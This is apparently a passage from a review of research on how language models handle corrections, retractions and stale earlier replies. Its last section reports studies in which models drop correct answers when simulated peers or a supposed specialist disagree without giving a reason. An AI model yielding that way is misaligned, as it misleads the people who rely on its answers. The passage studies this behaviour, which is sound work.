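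Copying the states from late layers restored 78.1% on average, while copying those from early and middle layers restored none. Copying only the old values' keys restored 49.2%. These keys evidently drew attention that should have gone to the current value, and this mattered mainly late in the computation. In Llama-3.1-8B, shifting attention from old to current values corrected 395 of 467 old-value errors. Attention can therefore change the answer in this model too, but the result doesn't show that misdirected attention caused the errors.

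Repeating the old value makes some models more likely to answer with it, even when the user repeats it to say that it no longer applies. In one example, a user preferred to learn visually, switched to reading, and later added that "visual" was an earlier choice and no longer current. Asked for the latest preference, Qwen2.5-7B answered "visual". In a set of such conversations, moving the reminder closer to the question, without changing its wording, raised the share of answers that gave the old value from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o never gave the old value with the reminder in either position.

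Text that follows a correction can also undo its effect. In Pythia-160M, a very small model, Guo and colleagues replaced the key of the updated value with a copy from a successful run. This fixed 92.8% of failures when the question came immediately afterwards, but only 8.7% when the rest of the conversation, including another mention of the old value, came before the question.

Most of this evidence comes from small models with open weights, and no single model provides direct support for the whole explanation. Later text leaves earlier cache entries unchanged because of the architecture. Experiments on Qwen2.5-7B and Pythia-160M support the claim that misdirected attention causes models to answer with the old value. Outsiders can observe only the answers of the models most people use, so applying the explanation to those models is an inference.

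It is also unclear how much interference explains when there is only one old value, as in most ordinary corrections. After a single update, Qwen2.5-7B returned the old value in 1 of 72 trials and Llama-3.1-8B in 2 of 72. Yet a single rejected proposal lowered accuracy in the tests with school mathematics and tool calls, possibly because those tasks require a model to use the right value at several steps. If each step went wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, a task with 20 steps would fail about 18% of the time. Nobody seems to have tested whether errors build up this way.

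### How models handle "not"

A retraction often negates an earlier claim, so its effect depends on how well the model handles negation. Early language models were poor at similar tasks. Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, gave models a hypothetical in which cats were vegetarians, then asked what families feed their cats. GPT-2 preferred the imaginary answer ("cabbages" over "fish") in 53.7% of such items, and still did in 51.9% when the second sentence began with "In reality". GPT-3 did much better, with its rate falling from 71.3% to 28.0%.

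Current models still make mistakes with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then asked them again with "not" added. When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version 37% to 71% of the time, depending on the model (40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna). Some of these repeated answers may not be failures to process "not", because "What is not the capital of Spain?" is an odd question and a model could reasonably treat the word as a mistake.

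Yoon and colleagues also examined how four of the open models succeeded in giving a different answer. The "not" changed the model's internal state in a similar way across many questions. Parts of the model that normally retrieve the original answer became less active, and other parts promoted another answer of the same type, such as "Paris". When the researchers removed this change from Gemma 3 12B, the model returned to the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases.

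Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the model suppresses the original answer by a certain amount, which may not be enough if that answer has strong support.

*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) gives a somewhat different account, in which models mainly build a representation of "not Y" and promote words that fit it, and rely less on suppressing Y. At the same time, some attention heads (the units that carry out attention) follow shortcuts learned in training and push towards the wrong answer. Both studies describe a competition between the negation and something that favours the original answer.

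If a retraction works the same way, it should fail more often when the withdrawn content has strong support elsewhere in the context. But both studies tested a "not" within a single sentence or question, so applying their findings to a retraction several messages later is a plausible guess.

### When a conversation changes what a model represents as true

A conversation can shift how a model represents a whole topic, not just a particular value or answer, and a correction at the end may not fully shift it back. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in Gemma 3 27B, using yes-or-no questions with known answers to find a direction in the model's internal state that separates true answers from false ones. The margin along this direction is positive when the model represents true answers as more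 factual than false ones, and negative when it does the reverse.

In one test, researchers gave the model a prewritten conversation in which it appeared to describe the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. By the end, the margin for questions about chakras had turned negative, and accuracy on them had dropped from 77.8% to zero. For general science questions, the margin stayed roughly the same and accuracy fell only from 99% to 95%. The model hadn't written the conversation, so the text alone was enough to produce the change.

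Lampinen and colleagues then added one more exchange. The user told the model that it had been under evaluation and asked it to report any problems in its replies. In the scripted answer, the model criticized its earlier replies and gave examples. This moved the margin for the chakra questions back considerably, but not above chance.

This result closely parallels a correction that registers without undoing all of the earlier influence. However, it comes from one conversation, and the final exchange criticized the earlier replies in general, so it may not have covered every question in the test. The margin measures the model's internal state, and the experiment doesn't establish that this state causes the answers. Surprisingly, the margin for general science questions worsened after the self-criticism, while accuracy on them stayed at about 95%.

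The shift may come from the model adapting to the role the conversation gives it, rather than from a lasting change in what it represents as true. Lampinen and colleagues suggest this explanation because of two results. When a script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the representations swung back and forth depending on whose turn it was. They changed much less after a story that was clearly fiction. On this view, the self-criticism had only a partial effect because one exchange in a new role had to compete with a whole conversation in the old one.

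### How this compares with human memory

According to the retrieval account of human memory, a retracted claim comes to mind automatically, while people have to search for the retraction. The model results are similar in that a model can answer from the old information even when the right information is available.

Separating old information from new also seems to help both models and people. Qwen2.5-7B did better when the old values belonged to other variables, and people remember new items better when those items belong to a different category from the earlier ones. The staged break in the update stream resembles the virtual-reality experiment in which people relied less on a clue when the location changed between the clue and its retraction.

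However, the balance between the two kinds of interference appears to be reversed in models. In the human experiments most like Chattaraj and Raj's, people learn a new partner for a word they had already paired with another, and the new pairs usually disrupt memory of the old ones more than the old pairs disrupt memory of the new. The models instead did worse on the latest values. The comparison is loose because people have to remember the pairs, while the model has the full text in its context. It also doesn't mean that models and people respond to retractions in opposite ways, because in the continued influence effect, earlier information persists in people too.

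People also seem better than models at setting old information aside. Wang and Sun cite research in which interference levelled off after a certain number of items and people could forget material when told to. In their own tests, the models' accuracy kept falling, and an instruction to forget barely helped. But those tests date from spring 2025. GPT-5 and Gemini have since scored perfectly with 256 old values, so the best models can now do at least the simpler version of the task.

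Reminders of the old content may also affect people and language models differently. In the eye-tracking study of news stories, people relied less on the original cause when the correction mentioned it again and ruled it out. In Qwen2.5-7B, a reminder that a preference was out of date did more harm the closer it was to the question. The experiments aren't equivalent, because the first compared corrections with and without a reminder, while the second only changed the reminder's position. GPT-4o's perfect record in the same test also suggests that only some models have this weakness.

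## Models build on their own earlier answers

Withdrawn content can also keep influencing a model through the model's own replies. The model has usually answered before the correction arrives, and its answer becomes part of the context for everything it writes afterwards.

Suppose a user asks for a program that fetches share prices from an online service. The model writes a function `get_prices(api_key, retries)`, because such services require a key and sometimes fail to respond, and writes the rest of the program to match. The user then says that the prices are in a local file. The model changes the function to read the file but keeps both parameters, because the rest of the program still passes them. The program works and no longer mentions an online service, but the function's parameters still come from the requirement the user withdrew.

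The reply a model writes after a correction still depends on the original request in two ways. The model can draw on the request directly, and it can draw on its first reply, which it wrote in response to that request. Deleting the request from the context removes only the direct influence. Any conclusions the model drew from the request are still in the first reply, even if that reply never repeats the request.

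An experiment could separate the influence of the withdrawn request from that of the model's first reply by comparing four versions of a conversation, containing both, only the request, only the reply, or neither. Nobody seems to have done this for withdrawn requests, but several studies have changed or removed the model's replies.

### Answering too early

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split 600 instructions into small pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. Across six kinds of task, 15 models scored 39% lower on average than when they got the whole instruction at once. Splitting the instructions did little harm by itself, since the models kept about 95% of their original score when a single message listed all the pieces.

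In coding and mathematics, models scored lower when they answered early. When a model made its first full attempt in the first fifth of a conversation, the average score was 30.9 out of 100. The average rose with each later fifth, to 40.5, 51.7, 60.4 and 64.4. In the other four tasks, the models mostly attempted an answer straight away, so the timing varied too little to compare.

Laban and Hayashi suggest that early answers contain guesses about missing details, and that these guesses conflict with what the user says later. But the result is only a correlation, and the design may have produced part of it. Each conversation stopped as soon as the model gave a correct answer. If the researchers measured timing against the turns that actually took place, a correct first attempt always fell in the last fifth, which would raise the score for late attempts. The pattern also has exceptions. The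 reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 66.4 when it first answered in the fourth fifth of the conversation and 50.2 when it first answered in the last fifth.

Each model attempted every instruction ten times, so its short and long replies to the same instruction can be compared, which reduces the effect of differences between problems. In five of the six tasks, a model's runs with the longest replies scored lower than its runs with the shortest. In coding, the longest averaged 42.5 and the shortest 55.3. Longer replies may contain more assumptions that cause trouble later, but a model that has already gone wrong may also write more.

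Even correct programs from these conversations showed signs of patching, averaging 850 characters compared with 668 for correct programs written from a complete instruction. The averages may cover different sets of problems, since the models solved fewer in conversation. Still, a test that only checks whether a program works would miss code left over from earlier answers.

The simulated user in this study only adds details and never says an answer is wrong. The study therefore measures how well models revise their own guesses as new information arrives, but not how well they respond to an explicit correction.

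### Ambiguity as a rival explanation

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) blame unresolved ambiguity. Training rewards models for being helpful, so it makes sense for them to guess what a typical user wants instead of asking question after question. The simulated user then continues without objecting to the guess, and the model may treat this as approval. On this view, the model is still capable of doing the task but has misunderstood what the user wants.

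Liu and colleagues reran four of the tasks with the details in a more natural order, and the drop remained. GPT-5.2 fell from 92.7% to 48.5%, and a reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 94.7% to 60.8%. When another model rewrote the conversation as one complete request, the scores rose to 72.6% and 81.9%. The researchers take this as support for their explanation, but the rewriting removed the model's earlier answers along with the ambiguity. One of the rules their system derived for rewriting was to ignore the AI's responses and use only details from the user.

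Ambiguity explains why models guess early better than it explains why they keep doing badly after the user has supplied every detail. In one of Laban and Hayashi's tests, the user ended the conversation by restating the whole task. GPT-4o then scored 76.6, compared with 90.9 when it received the same list of details without the preceding conversation. The user had made the task clear but hadn't rejected the earlier answers, so the model might reasonably have treated them as acceptable work to build on.

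In a summarization task, models gave extra weight to both the first and the last message at the expense of those in between. The user supplied new documents with each message, and the model updated its summary. By the eighth message, 20% of the citations were to documents from that message, and only 8% each to those from the second and third. A late correction can therefore have too much influence on some parts of an answer and too little on others.

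### Traces of an abandoned interpretation

The study by Lin and colleagues comes closer to a real correction, because a later message settles which reading of an ambiguous request the user meant. They define contamination in terms of how well an output y supports the old and new readings:

C = max(0, φ(y, old) − φ(y, new))

Here φ measures how strongly the output supports a reading. Taken literally, this formula gives zero whenever the output fits the new reading at least as well as the old one. A memo that is mostly a postmortem would then score zero even if it kept the tone of a board presentation. In practice, Gemini 2.5 Pro applied a broader test, judging whether the final output had kept traces of the old reading in its wording, meaning or structure.

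The order of the messages affected how often the models succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 50.0% of tasks when the clarification came first and 42.8% when the ambiguous request came first. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 55.4% and 45.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro satisfied the explicit constraints almost equally often in both orders (74.2% and 74.1%), so its lower success rate in the second order didn't come from overlooking more of them.

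This fits the idea that the model's early reading of a request shapes the rest of the conversation. But a bias towards the last message could have the same effect if the model follows the clarification and neglects parts of the original request. Contamination also did not consistently increase when the ambiguous request came first, as it should have if early readings caused the lower success.

The differences between types of task were larger. The table's success and contamination figures come from conversations that began with the ambiguous request. The last two columns come from a separate test of whether the models acknowledged the clarification and whether they revised their work.

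| Type of task | Success | Contamination score | Acknowledged | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 69.3% | 0.125 | 84.0% | 94.3% |
| Planning | 37.5% | 0.141 | 96.4% | 93.3% |
| Coding | 24.4% | 0.256 | 93.5% | 86.4% |

Contamination was about twice as high in coding as in writing. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the structure of code. A writer can fix an early assumption sentence by sentence, but in a program the assumption may affect the interface, the data format and the order of the steps. This is plausible, but the coding tasks were also much harder for these models, and the study didn't match the tasks for difficulty. The contamination figures are average scores, not percentages (the average in another of their tests was 1.20), so the coding average of 0.256 suggests that most programs had few traces or none.

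How often models acknowledge a clarification without revising their work also depends on the task. In coding, the figures in the table imply that this happened in at least 7.1% of cases and at most 13.6%, the share with no revision. In writing, it happened in at most 5.7%. Over all tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro acknowledged clarifications slightly more often than it revised, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did the reverse. A statement such as "Got it, this is for a postmortem" is therefore weakest as evidence of revision in coding, where an overlooked assumption may also be hardest to spot.

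These results come from two models released in 2025, one of which also graded the outputs. The experiment never removed the model's first draft while keeping the user's ambiguous request, so it is unclear which of the two the traces came from. In a small additional test, telling the model to discard its earlier assumptions and rebuild the answer removed the measured contamination, which suggests that the model had been patching its old answer.

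### Planting mistakes in the history

Researchers can test how earlier replies affect a model by writing those replies themselves. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each. At every turn, the user named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. The researchers filled the history with replies of their own and controlled how many were wrong. They counted a step as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong.

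The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models handled long conversations better, and very large ones such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect after an error-free history. But they too became less accurate as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to training, which teaches models to continue a text plausibly, and a history full of mistakes plausibly continues with more mistakes.

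In the share-price program, a particular assumption survives from one draft to the next, whereas in self-conditioning, as in the running total, past errors of any kind make new errors more likely. Both processes could affect a conversation in which a user has to correct the model repeatedly.

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, planted wrong answers in conversations as if the model had given them, then asked the same question again. On 43 problems about geometric shapes, this lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 37% on average. If a model always solved a problem correctly on its own, the planted answer was a random number from 0 to 100. So even an answer the model would probably never have given could mislead it.

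Repetition made this worse. In tests of three small models on multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell by 10% to 42% after one planted mistake and by 24% to 62% after five. Nam and colleagues also checked which wrong options seven small models chose on a set of difficult science questions with four options. After ten planted mistakes, 75% to 99% of each model's wrong answers repeated the planted one, compared with about 33% if it had chosen among the three wrong options at random.

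Models can copy the form of an earlier answer even when the answer is correct. For five programming problems, the researchers planted working but unusual solutions. One was a table of the answers for every possible input. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated that program exactly, while GPT-4.1 made small changes in style. When five earlier replies contained the unusual solution, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the same program in all 50 attempts at three of the five problems. Without the planted replies, it wrote 13, 3 and 27 different programs for these problems. If an approach can persist when nothing calls for it, one chosen to meet a requirement could also persist after that requirement is withdrawn.

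It is less clear whether models give their own words special weight. On controversial questions, they switched sides in 28% of responses when the opposing view appeared as their own earlier answer, and in 18% when the user expressed it. But on the geometry problems, wrong suggestions from the user did slightly more damage than mistakes attributed to the model, and in coding they did clearly more. None of these conversations included a correction, so the results show how strongly earlier answers influence a model when nobody has rejected them.

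### Removing the model's replies

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real conversation that resembles the share-price example. A user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for simplifying complex data, and later asked to switch to a different method, t-SNE. The model reused a setting from its UMAP code that didn't fit the new program, which caused a bug. It wrote a correct program when the UMAP code was left out of the context.

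To see how common such carry-over is, the researchers had another model examine 729 replies by GPT-5.2 in real conversations. It flagged 14.3% of them, most often because GPT-5.2 had followed the direction of an earlier reply instead of the user's latest instruction. When they replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and retested the three most common kinds of problem, all the flagged problems of those kinds disappeared.

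This shows that length alone didn't cause the problems. But the perfect result is less impressive than it looks, because a model can't carry over an assumption from a reply that is no longer there. The researchers also retested only cases that had gone wrong, and some might have gone right on a second attempt anyway.

Huang and colleagues also removed the model's earlier replies from conversations that revealed mathematics problems piece by piece, which restored part of the lost accuracy. In ordinary conversations, however, removing all the replies made answers slightly worse. Users refer back to earlier replies with remarks such as "The second one is not working", which makes little sense once the list is gone.

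In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with the tasks from Laban and Hayashi's study. They took 2,973 finished conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They replaced every model reply before the last with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages the same, and had the model write its final answer again.

Replacing each of the models' replies with a single word raised the average score from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same models had lost about 0.19 on average when they got the task in pieces instead of all at once, so the replacement recovered only about a seventh of the loss. Most of the loss must have other causes, such as the difficulty of combining details from many messages. In a smaller sample, filler as long as the original replies worked as well as the single word, so the gain didn't come from shortening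 the conversation.

The average effect was small, but it combined large effects in both directions. Removing the replies raised scores by 0.223 in tasks that required calling software functions, but lowered them by 0.133 in coding. It also lowered DeepSeek V3.2's average score by 0.149. Among the tasks with a right or wrong answer, it turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these changes are probably due to chance. When the researchers repeated 60 of their strongest interventions on single replies, only 43 gave the same kind of result all three times.

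The result for coding can be reconciled with Lin and colleagues' finding that code keeps the most traces of an old reading, because a draft can contain both stale assumptions and useful work. In the conversations Li and colleagues studied, the user never withdrew anything, so the early programs were often just incomplete, and removing them could easily do more harm than good. After a major change of requirements, more of the old program would be wrong, and removing it might help.

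The team also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when given the complete instruction. At least one replacement improved the outcome in 63.7% of these conversations. This figure probably overstates how much harm single replies do, because each conversation had about six replies to replace and an outcome that is already a failure can hardly get worse.

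Replacing an earlier reply helped slightly more than replacing a later one, but the correlation was weak (−0.14). The distance between the replaced reply and the final message made practically no difference (−0.005). If a model's first answer determined the rest of the conversation, replacing that answer should help clearly more than replacing later ones. Harmful assumptions can apparently enter at almost any point, so the timing of the first answer can only partly explain the low scores.

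### Whether reasoning models still do this

In the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models that reason before answering were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of nothing but mistakes as after a correct one. Their reasoning didn't refer to their earlier answers. Training for correct results may have made these models less likely to continue a pattern, and the software also removed their earlier reasoning from the context.

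Reasoning hasn't solved the problem in other tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned before answering, but its accuracy still fell in the experiments with planted mistakes. The performance of OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 fell about as much as that of other models when Laban and Hayashi's simulated user revealed tasks in pieces. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the newest models in these studies, had the smallest loss of the five that Li and colleagues tested, at 0.137, but removing its earlier replies still improved its average score.

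The difference may depend on whether the model starts again. In the running-total task, the user's messages contain everything the model needs, so it can ignore its earlier answers. When a user asks for a change to a program or a memo, the earlier draft is often part of the task. Even a model that reasons carefully about how to edit the draft can keep an assumption it never checks. Nobody seems to have tested this by giving the same reasoning model the same correction and asking it either to edit its draft or to write a new one.

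### The parallel with human updating

According to the model-updating account, readers may give up a retracted cause without revising everything they had inferred from it. The language model makes a similar error in the share-price program when it replaces the online service but keeps the inputs it had added because of that service, even though the reason for them is gone.

The reasons for keeping outdated material may differ, however. According to the updating account, readers resist giving up a cause partly because this leaves the event unexplained. Dropping the online service leaves no such gap in the program, because the file now supplies the prices. The function's unneeded inputs remain because the program runs with them, and removing them would mean changing every part of the program that uses the function.

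A corrected claim can keep influencing people and language models even if they drew no conclusions from it before the correction. In one of Johnson and Seifert's warehouse-fire experiments, correcting people immediately worked no better than correcting them later. Language models lost accuracy even when a single message contained both a proposal and its rejection.

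## How models weigh a correction against the evidence it withdraws

Most of the model experiments so far involved requirements, such as how many bags of onions to buy, while the human experiments involved facts, such as whether a closet contained paint and gas cylinders. A correction to a fact can itself be wrong, so the recipient has to decide how much weight to give it against the original claim. Models can err by continuing to rely on a claim that someone has rightly withdrawn, or by giving up a correct answer because someone has wrongly disputed it.

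### The missing fire experiment

Nobody seems to have run the three-condition warehouse-fire experiment on language models. Anyone who does would need to rewrite the story first, because descriptions of the original are probably in the models' training data.

The closest match is *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), which includes a fire scenario with a false cause and a corrected condition. But the model learns the misinformation in training, so the result doesn't show how a model handles a correction in its context.

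Other studies each cover part of the design. Some compare a model's judgement with and without an earlier verdict, then tell the model to disregard the verdict. A study of medical diagnosis tracks the effect of misleading evidence over time but never withdraws the evidence. Tests of belief revision do withdraw a premise, but only in short logic puzzles. None combines a factual claim, a later retraction and both comparison groups.

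### Judges that have seen an earlier score

The study of model judges by Kapetanovic and colleagues comes closest to the full design. In their main experiment, eight models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts contained only the task, the text and the grading criteria. Others added that the text was a revision, and a third group also gave the attempt number and the score from a supposed earlier evaluation. That score was chosen at random from below the pass mark of 4, so it carried no information about the text.

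Seven of the eight models gave lower grades when the prompt contained an earlier score. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, while Llama-3.1-8B's grades hardly changed (0.01). With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the share of passing grades fell by 22 percentage points.

Using the score wasn't necessarily a mistake, since nobody told the models that it was random. A real low grade from an earlier judge would be some evidence of a weak text. But then a very low grade should count for more than a near miss, and in the one case that the researchers examined most closely, it didn't. The probability that GPT-4.1's grade for a piece of creative writing began with a 5 fell from 93% to almost zero, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. (They chose this text because the effect on it was strong, so it may not be typical.)

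On the one summarization task where the researchers tried it, telling GPT-4.1 to disregard the earlier score did not reduce the drop in the new grade, possibly because the prompt still revealed that the text had failed before. The instruction did stop the size of the earlier score from affecting the new grade. Without it, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new grade by about 0.27 points.

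The instruction worked better when GPT-4.1 sorted business messages into categories. On 222 messages that an older classifier had got wrong, GPT-4.1 was 15.8 percentage points more likely to give the old wrong label when the prompt included it. The instruction roughly halved this increase, to 7.7 points. In a second set, the instruction removed the average loss of accuracy, but GPT-4.1 still switched to the wrong label on 7 of the 163 messages that it sorted correctly when the label was absent, compared with 17 of 167 without the instruction.

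So the same instruction to the same model removed almost none of the influence in one task, about half in another and nearly all in a third. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step was no better, and on the summarization task it increased the drop from 0.43 to 0.63 points.

A warning can do more if it gives the judge a reason for doubt. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) had model judges check whether an answer cited an internet standard that a newer one had replaced. The judges saw summaries of both standards and, in most versions, a line from a record of which standards had been replaced. For 24 answers that cited a replaced standard, the researchers deleted the relevant entry, so the record wrongly listed the old standard as still in force.

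Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of these 24 errors from the summaries alone, but only 1 when it also had the faulty record. GPT-5.5's catches fell from 23 to 9 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 17 to 9. When the prompt warned that the record was incomplete, or presented it as an unverified note, all three models recovered most of the catches they had lost, but they also raised more false alarms about standards that were still valid. A smaller model, Gemma 4 26B, recovered at most 5 of the 13 catches it had lost.

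The result may differ from the grading study's because the prompts were different. An instruction to ignore a score gives no reason to doubt it, but a warning that a record has gaps does. The judges in the second study also had the documents, so they could work out the answer without the record. But the two studies used different models and tasks, and either could explain the difference.

Past verdicts also influence models newer than those in the grading study. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models decide refund and insurance requests by applying a written policy to the facts. Each prompt also contained three similar past cases. Changing only the recorded decisions in those cases from deny to approve raised approvals by 31 points in both GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, and by 54 points in DeepSeek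 V4.1 Flash.

These requests were close calls for DeepSeek, and the past cases were near-copies of them. In a separate test on real companies' policies, near-copies of some other request moved DeepSeek's approvals by only 9 points, versus 43 for near-copies of the request itself. These experiments did not test withdrawing the past decisions, so they show only that a retraction would have to undo a substantial influence.

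### Misleading evidence that nobody withdrew

Doctors often have to revise a first impression in light of later findings. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) turned each of 1,050 published case reports into a sequence of findings. After each finding, a model could wait for more or commit to one of ten diagnoses. They also marked the first point at which the findings were enough to identify the correct diagnosis.

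In one experiment, 318 cases each included an extra finding that pointed to a particular wrong diagnosis, weakly in one version and strongly in the other. When the finding came early, the strong version lowered accuracy by up to 26.7 percentage points compared with the weak one. The models still gave the wrong diagnosis a higher probability after all the original findings had arrived.

This resembles continued influence, but nobody retracted the misleading finding; later findings only outweighed it. Suppose a blood test suggests a rare infection. If the laboratory then reports that it mixed up two patients' samples, the doctor should ignore the result. If the laboratory stands by the result but a scan points to something else, the doctor should give the blood test less weight, but still some. Some lasting influence is therefore correct in this study, and the comparison doesn't establish whether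 the models gave the finding too much weight. Adding a condition in which the laboratory withdraws the finding would make the experiment a test of retraction.

The order of the findings gives clearer evidence of a problem, because order usually shouldn't matter once all the findings are in. When Feng and colleagues shuffled the findings before the decisive point, the outcome changed in 29.0% to 52.9% of cases, depending on the model. Some of these changes occurred because a model that commits early has seen different findings in each order. But outcomes also differed when the model waited for the decisive finding both times, even though the probabilities it then gave to the ten diagnoses were nearly the same. Order seems to have had more effect on when the models committed to a diagnosis than on the probabilities they assigned.

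Some of the changes were also noise. The model's next response after a repeated finding differed from its next response after irrelevant text in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons, although neither addition contained new information.

### Whether models give up a conclusion

Tests of belief revision directly measure whether a model abandons a conclusion when the basis for it changes. *Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) presents an early one, the Belief-R dataset, which is based on a classic psychology experiment. In one item, the model reads that a woman will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she does have one. It should conclude that she will study late.

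When people are then given a third premise, that she will study late if the library stays open, most withdraw the conclusion and say that she may or may not study late. If the third premise is instead that she will study late if she has textbooks to read, they keep the conclusion, since textbooks are just another reason to go. The dataset has 1,074 questions of the first kind and 670 of the second.

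Wilie and colleagues averaged accuracy over questions where the model should revise its conclusion and questions where it should keep it. The best models of the time, such as GPT-4 Turbo, reached only about 50%. A model that never revised would do as well, because it would be wrong whenever it should revise and right otherwise. Most of the smaller models almost never revised. Models that revised more often tended to do so when they should have kept the conclusion.

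However, the questions in Belief-R are about what "necessarily" follows, and in formal logic the conclusion still follows after the premise about the library's opening hours is added. To give the expected answer, a model has to assume that an open library is a condition for studying there, not just another reason to go. A model that applied logic strictly would therefore score badly. Belief-R also adds premises but never deletes any, so it doesn't test retraction.

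*DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) comes closer to testing a retraction. A model answers a logic puzzle with true, false or uncertain, then answers again after seeing an edited list of premises. The edit adds support for the conclusion, adds a fact that defeats it, removes a premise that supported it, or adds something irrelevant. Removing support is the nearest equivalent to a retraction, because the earlier list is still in the context but one of its premises no longer holds.

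Dhanda measured inertia, which is how often a model that was right at first kept its answer after an edit that should have changed it. The rate was 60% for Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, and 20% for Phi-4-mini. Qwen3-1.7B was right every time the edit added support, but wrong every time it removed support or added a defeating fact. The smaller Qwen3-0.6B answered "uncertain" after every edit, so it was right about removed support only by accident.

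These figures are very rough because each model answered only 20 or 30 puzzles, and some of the percentages may rest on a handful of cases. The errors after a removal may also have had nothing to do with the earlier premise. The correct answer after a removal was always "uncertain", which Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B never gave after any edit, so they might have failed even if they had seen only the edited list. The experiment did not test the models on the edited list alone.

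### Accepting corrections that are wrong

Models also often make the opposite mistake of giving up correct answers. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, had four small models answer 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model then saw the answers of six simulated peers, without any reasons, and answered again. In one condition, all six peers gave the correct answer, and in another, they all gave the same wrong one. In the mixed condition, three peers gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

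The table shows how often models gave up answers that were right and fixed answers that were wrong, in percent.

| Model | Right answers lost, mixed peers | Right answers lost, all peers wrong | Wrong answers fixed, mixed peers | Wrong answers fixed, all peers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 95.5 | 55.6 | 98.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7 | 61.3 | 24.4 | 39.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5 | 18.4 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
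| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8 | 79.6 | 44.0 | 59.0 |
| All four | 15.6 | 62.9 | 32.7 | 51.5 |

When a model's peers all gave the wrong answer, the rate at which it changed a right answer to a wrong one was 47.3 points higher than when the peers' answers were mixed. When the peers all gave the right answer, the rate of changes from wrong to right was 18.8 points higher than with mixed peers. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct.

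Part of this gap comes from the design. The mixed group already leaned towards the right answer, so replacing it with six wrong peers was a bigger change than replacing it with six right ones. Among unanimous groups alone, the gap narrows to 62.9% against 51.5%, and for Qwen2.5-7B it disappears. This comparison is also uneven, because the questions a model gets wrong at first are probably harder, and any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while a wrong answer becomes right only if the model picks one particular option. The asymmetry is uncertain, but three of the four models changed most of their right answers when all their peers disagreed.

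Whether such changes do more harm than good depends on how accurate the model was to begin with. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, work this out for yes-or-no questions. Let a be the share of first answers that are correct, h the rate at which the model reverses correct answers, and b the rate at which it reverses wrong ones. The change in accuracy is

(1 − a)b − ah

Changing answers in response to disagreement raises a model's accuracy only if b/h is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is its initial accuracy, b is the share of wrong answers it corrects, and h is the share of right answers it reverses. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right and then reverses 10% of its right answers when someone disagrees. It loses 9 correct answers, so it has to fix 9 of its 10 errors to break even. The more accurate a model is, the more selective it has to be about which answers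 it changes.

Tang and Lin tested five models on 1,989 questions about medical abstracts, scientific claims and contracts, with the relevant text in the prompt. After a model answered, they told it in a second prompt that another assistant disagreed, without giving a reason. This assistant was anonymous in one version and a specialist in the field in another.

When the specialist disagreed, accuracy fell for all five models, by 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini changed 16.9% of its correct answers when the specialist disagreed and 10.0% when the anonymous assistant did. All five models reversed wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones, but the difference was too small to prevent a loss of accuracy. For the proprietary models, the first rate was at most 2.9 times the second, and it would have needed to be roughly 5 to 9 times. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash lost accuracy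 because of the disagreement itself rather than the specialist label.

The five models are fairly old, but Tang and Lin also tested four newer ones on 250 questions. GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash also lost accuracy. Only Claude Opus 4.8 was selective enough to avoid a loss.

The disagreeing assistant in this experiment always took the opposite side, so it was wrong whenever the model was right. If the model is 90% accurate, such a "specialist" is right only 10% of the time. Real specialists are far more reliable, and deferring to them more often might raise accuracy. The experiment measures how easily models yield to unexplained disagreement, but not how much harm this does in practice.

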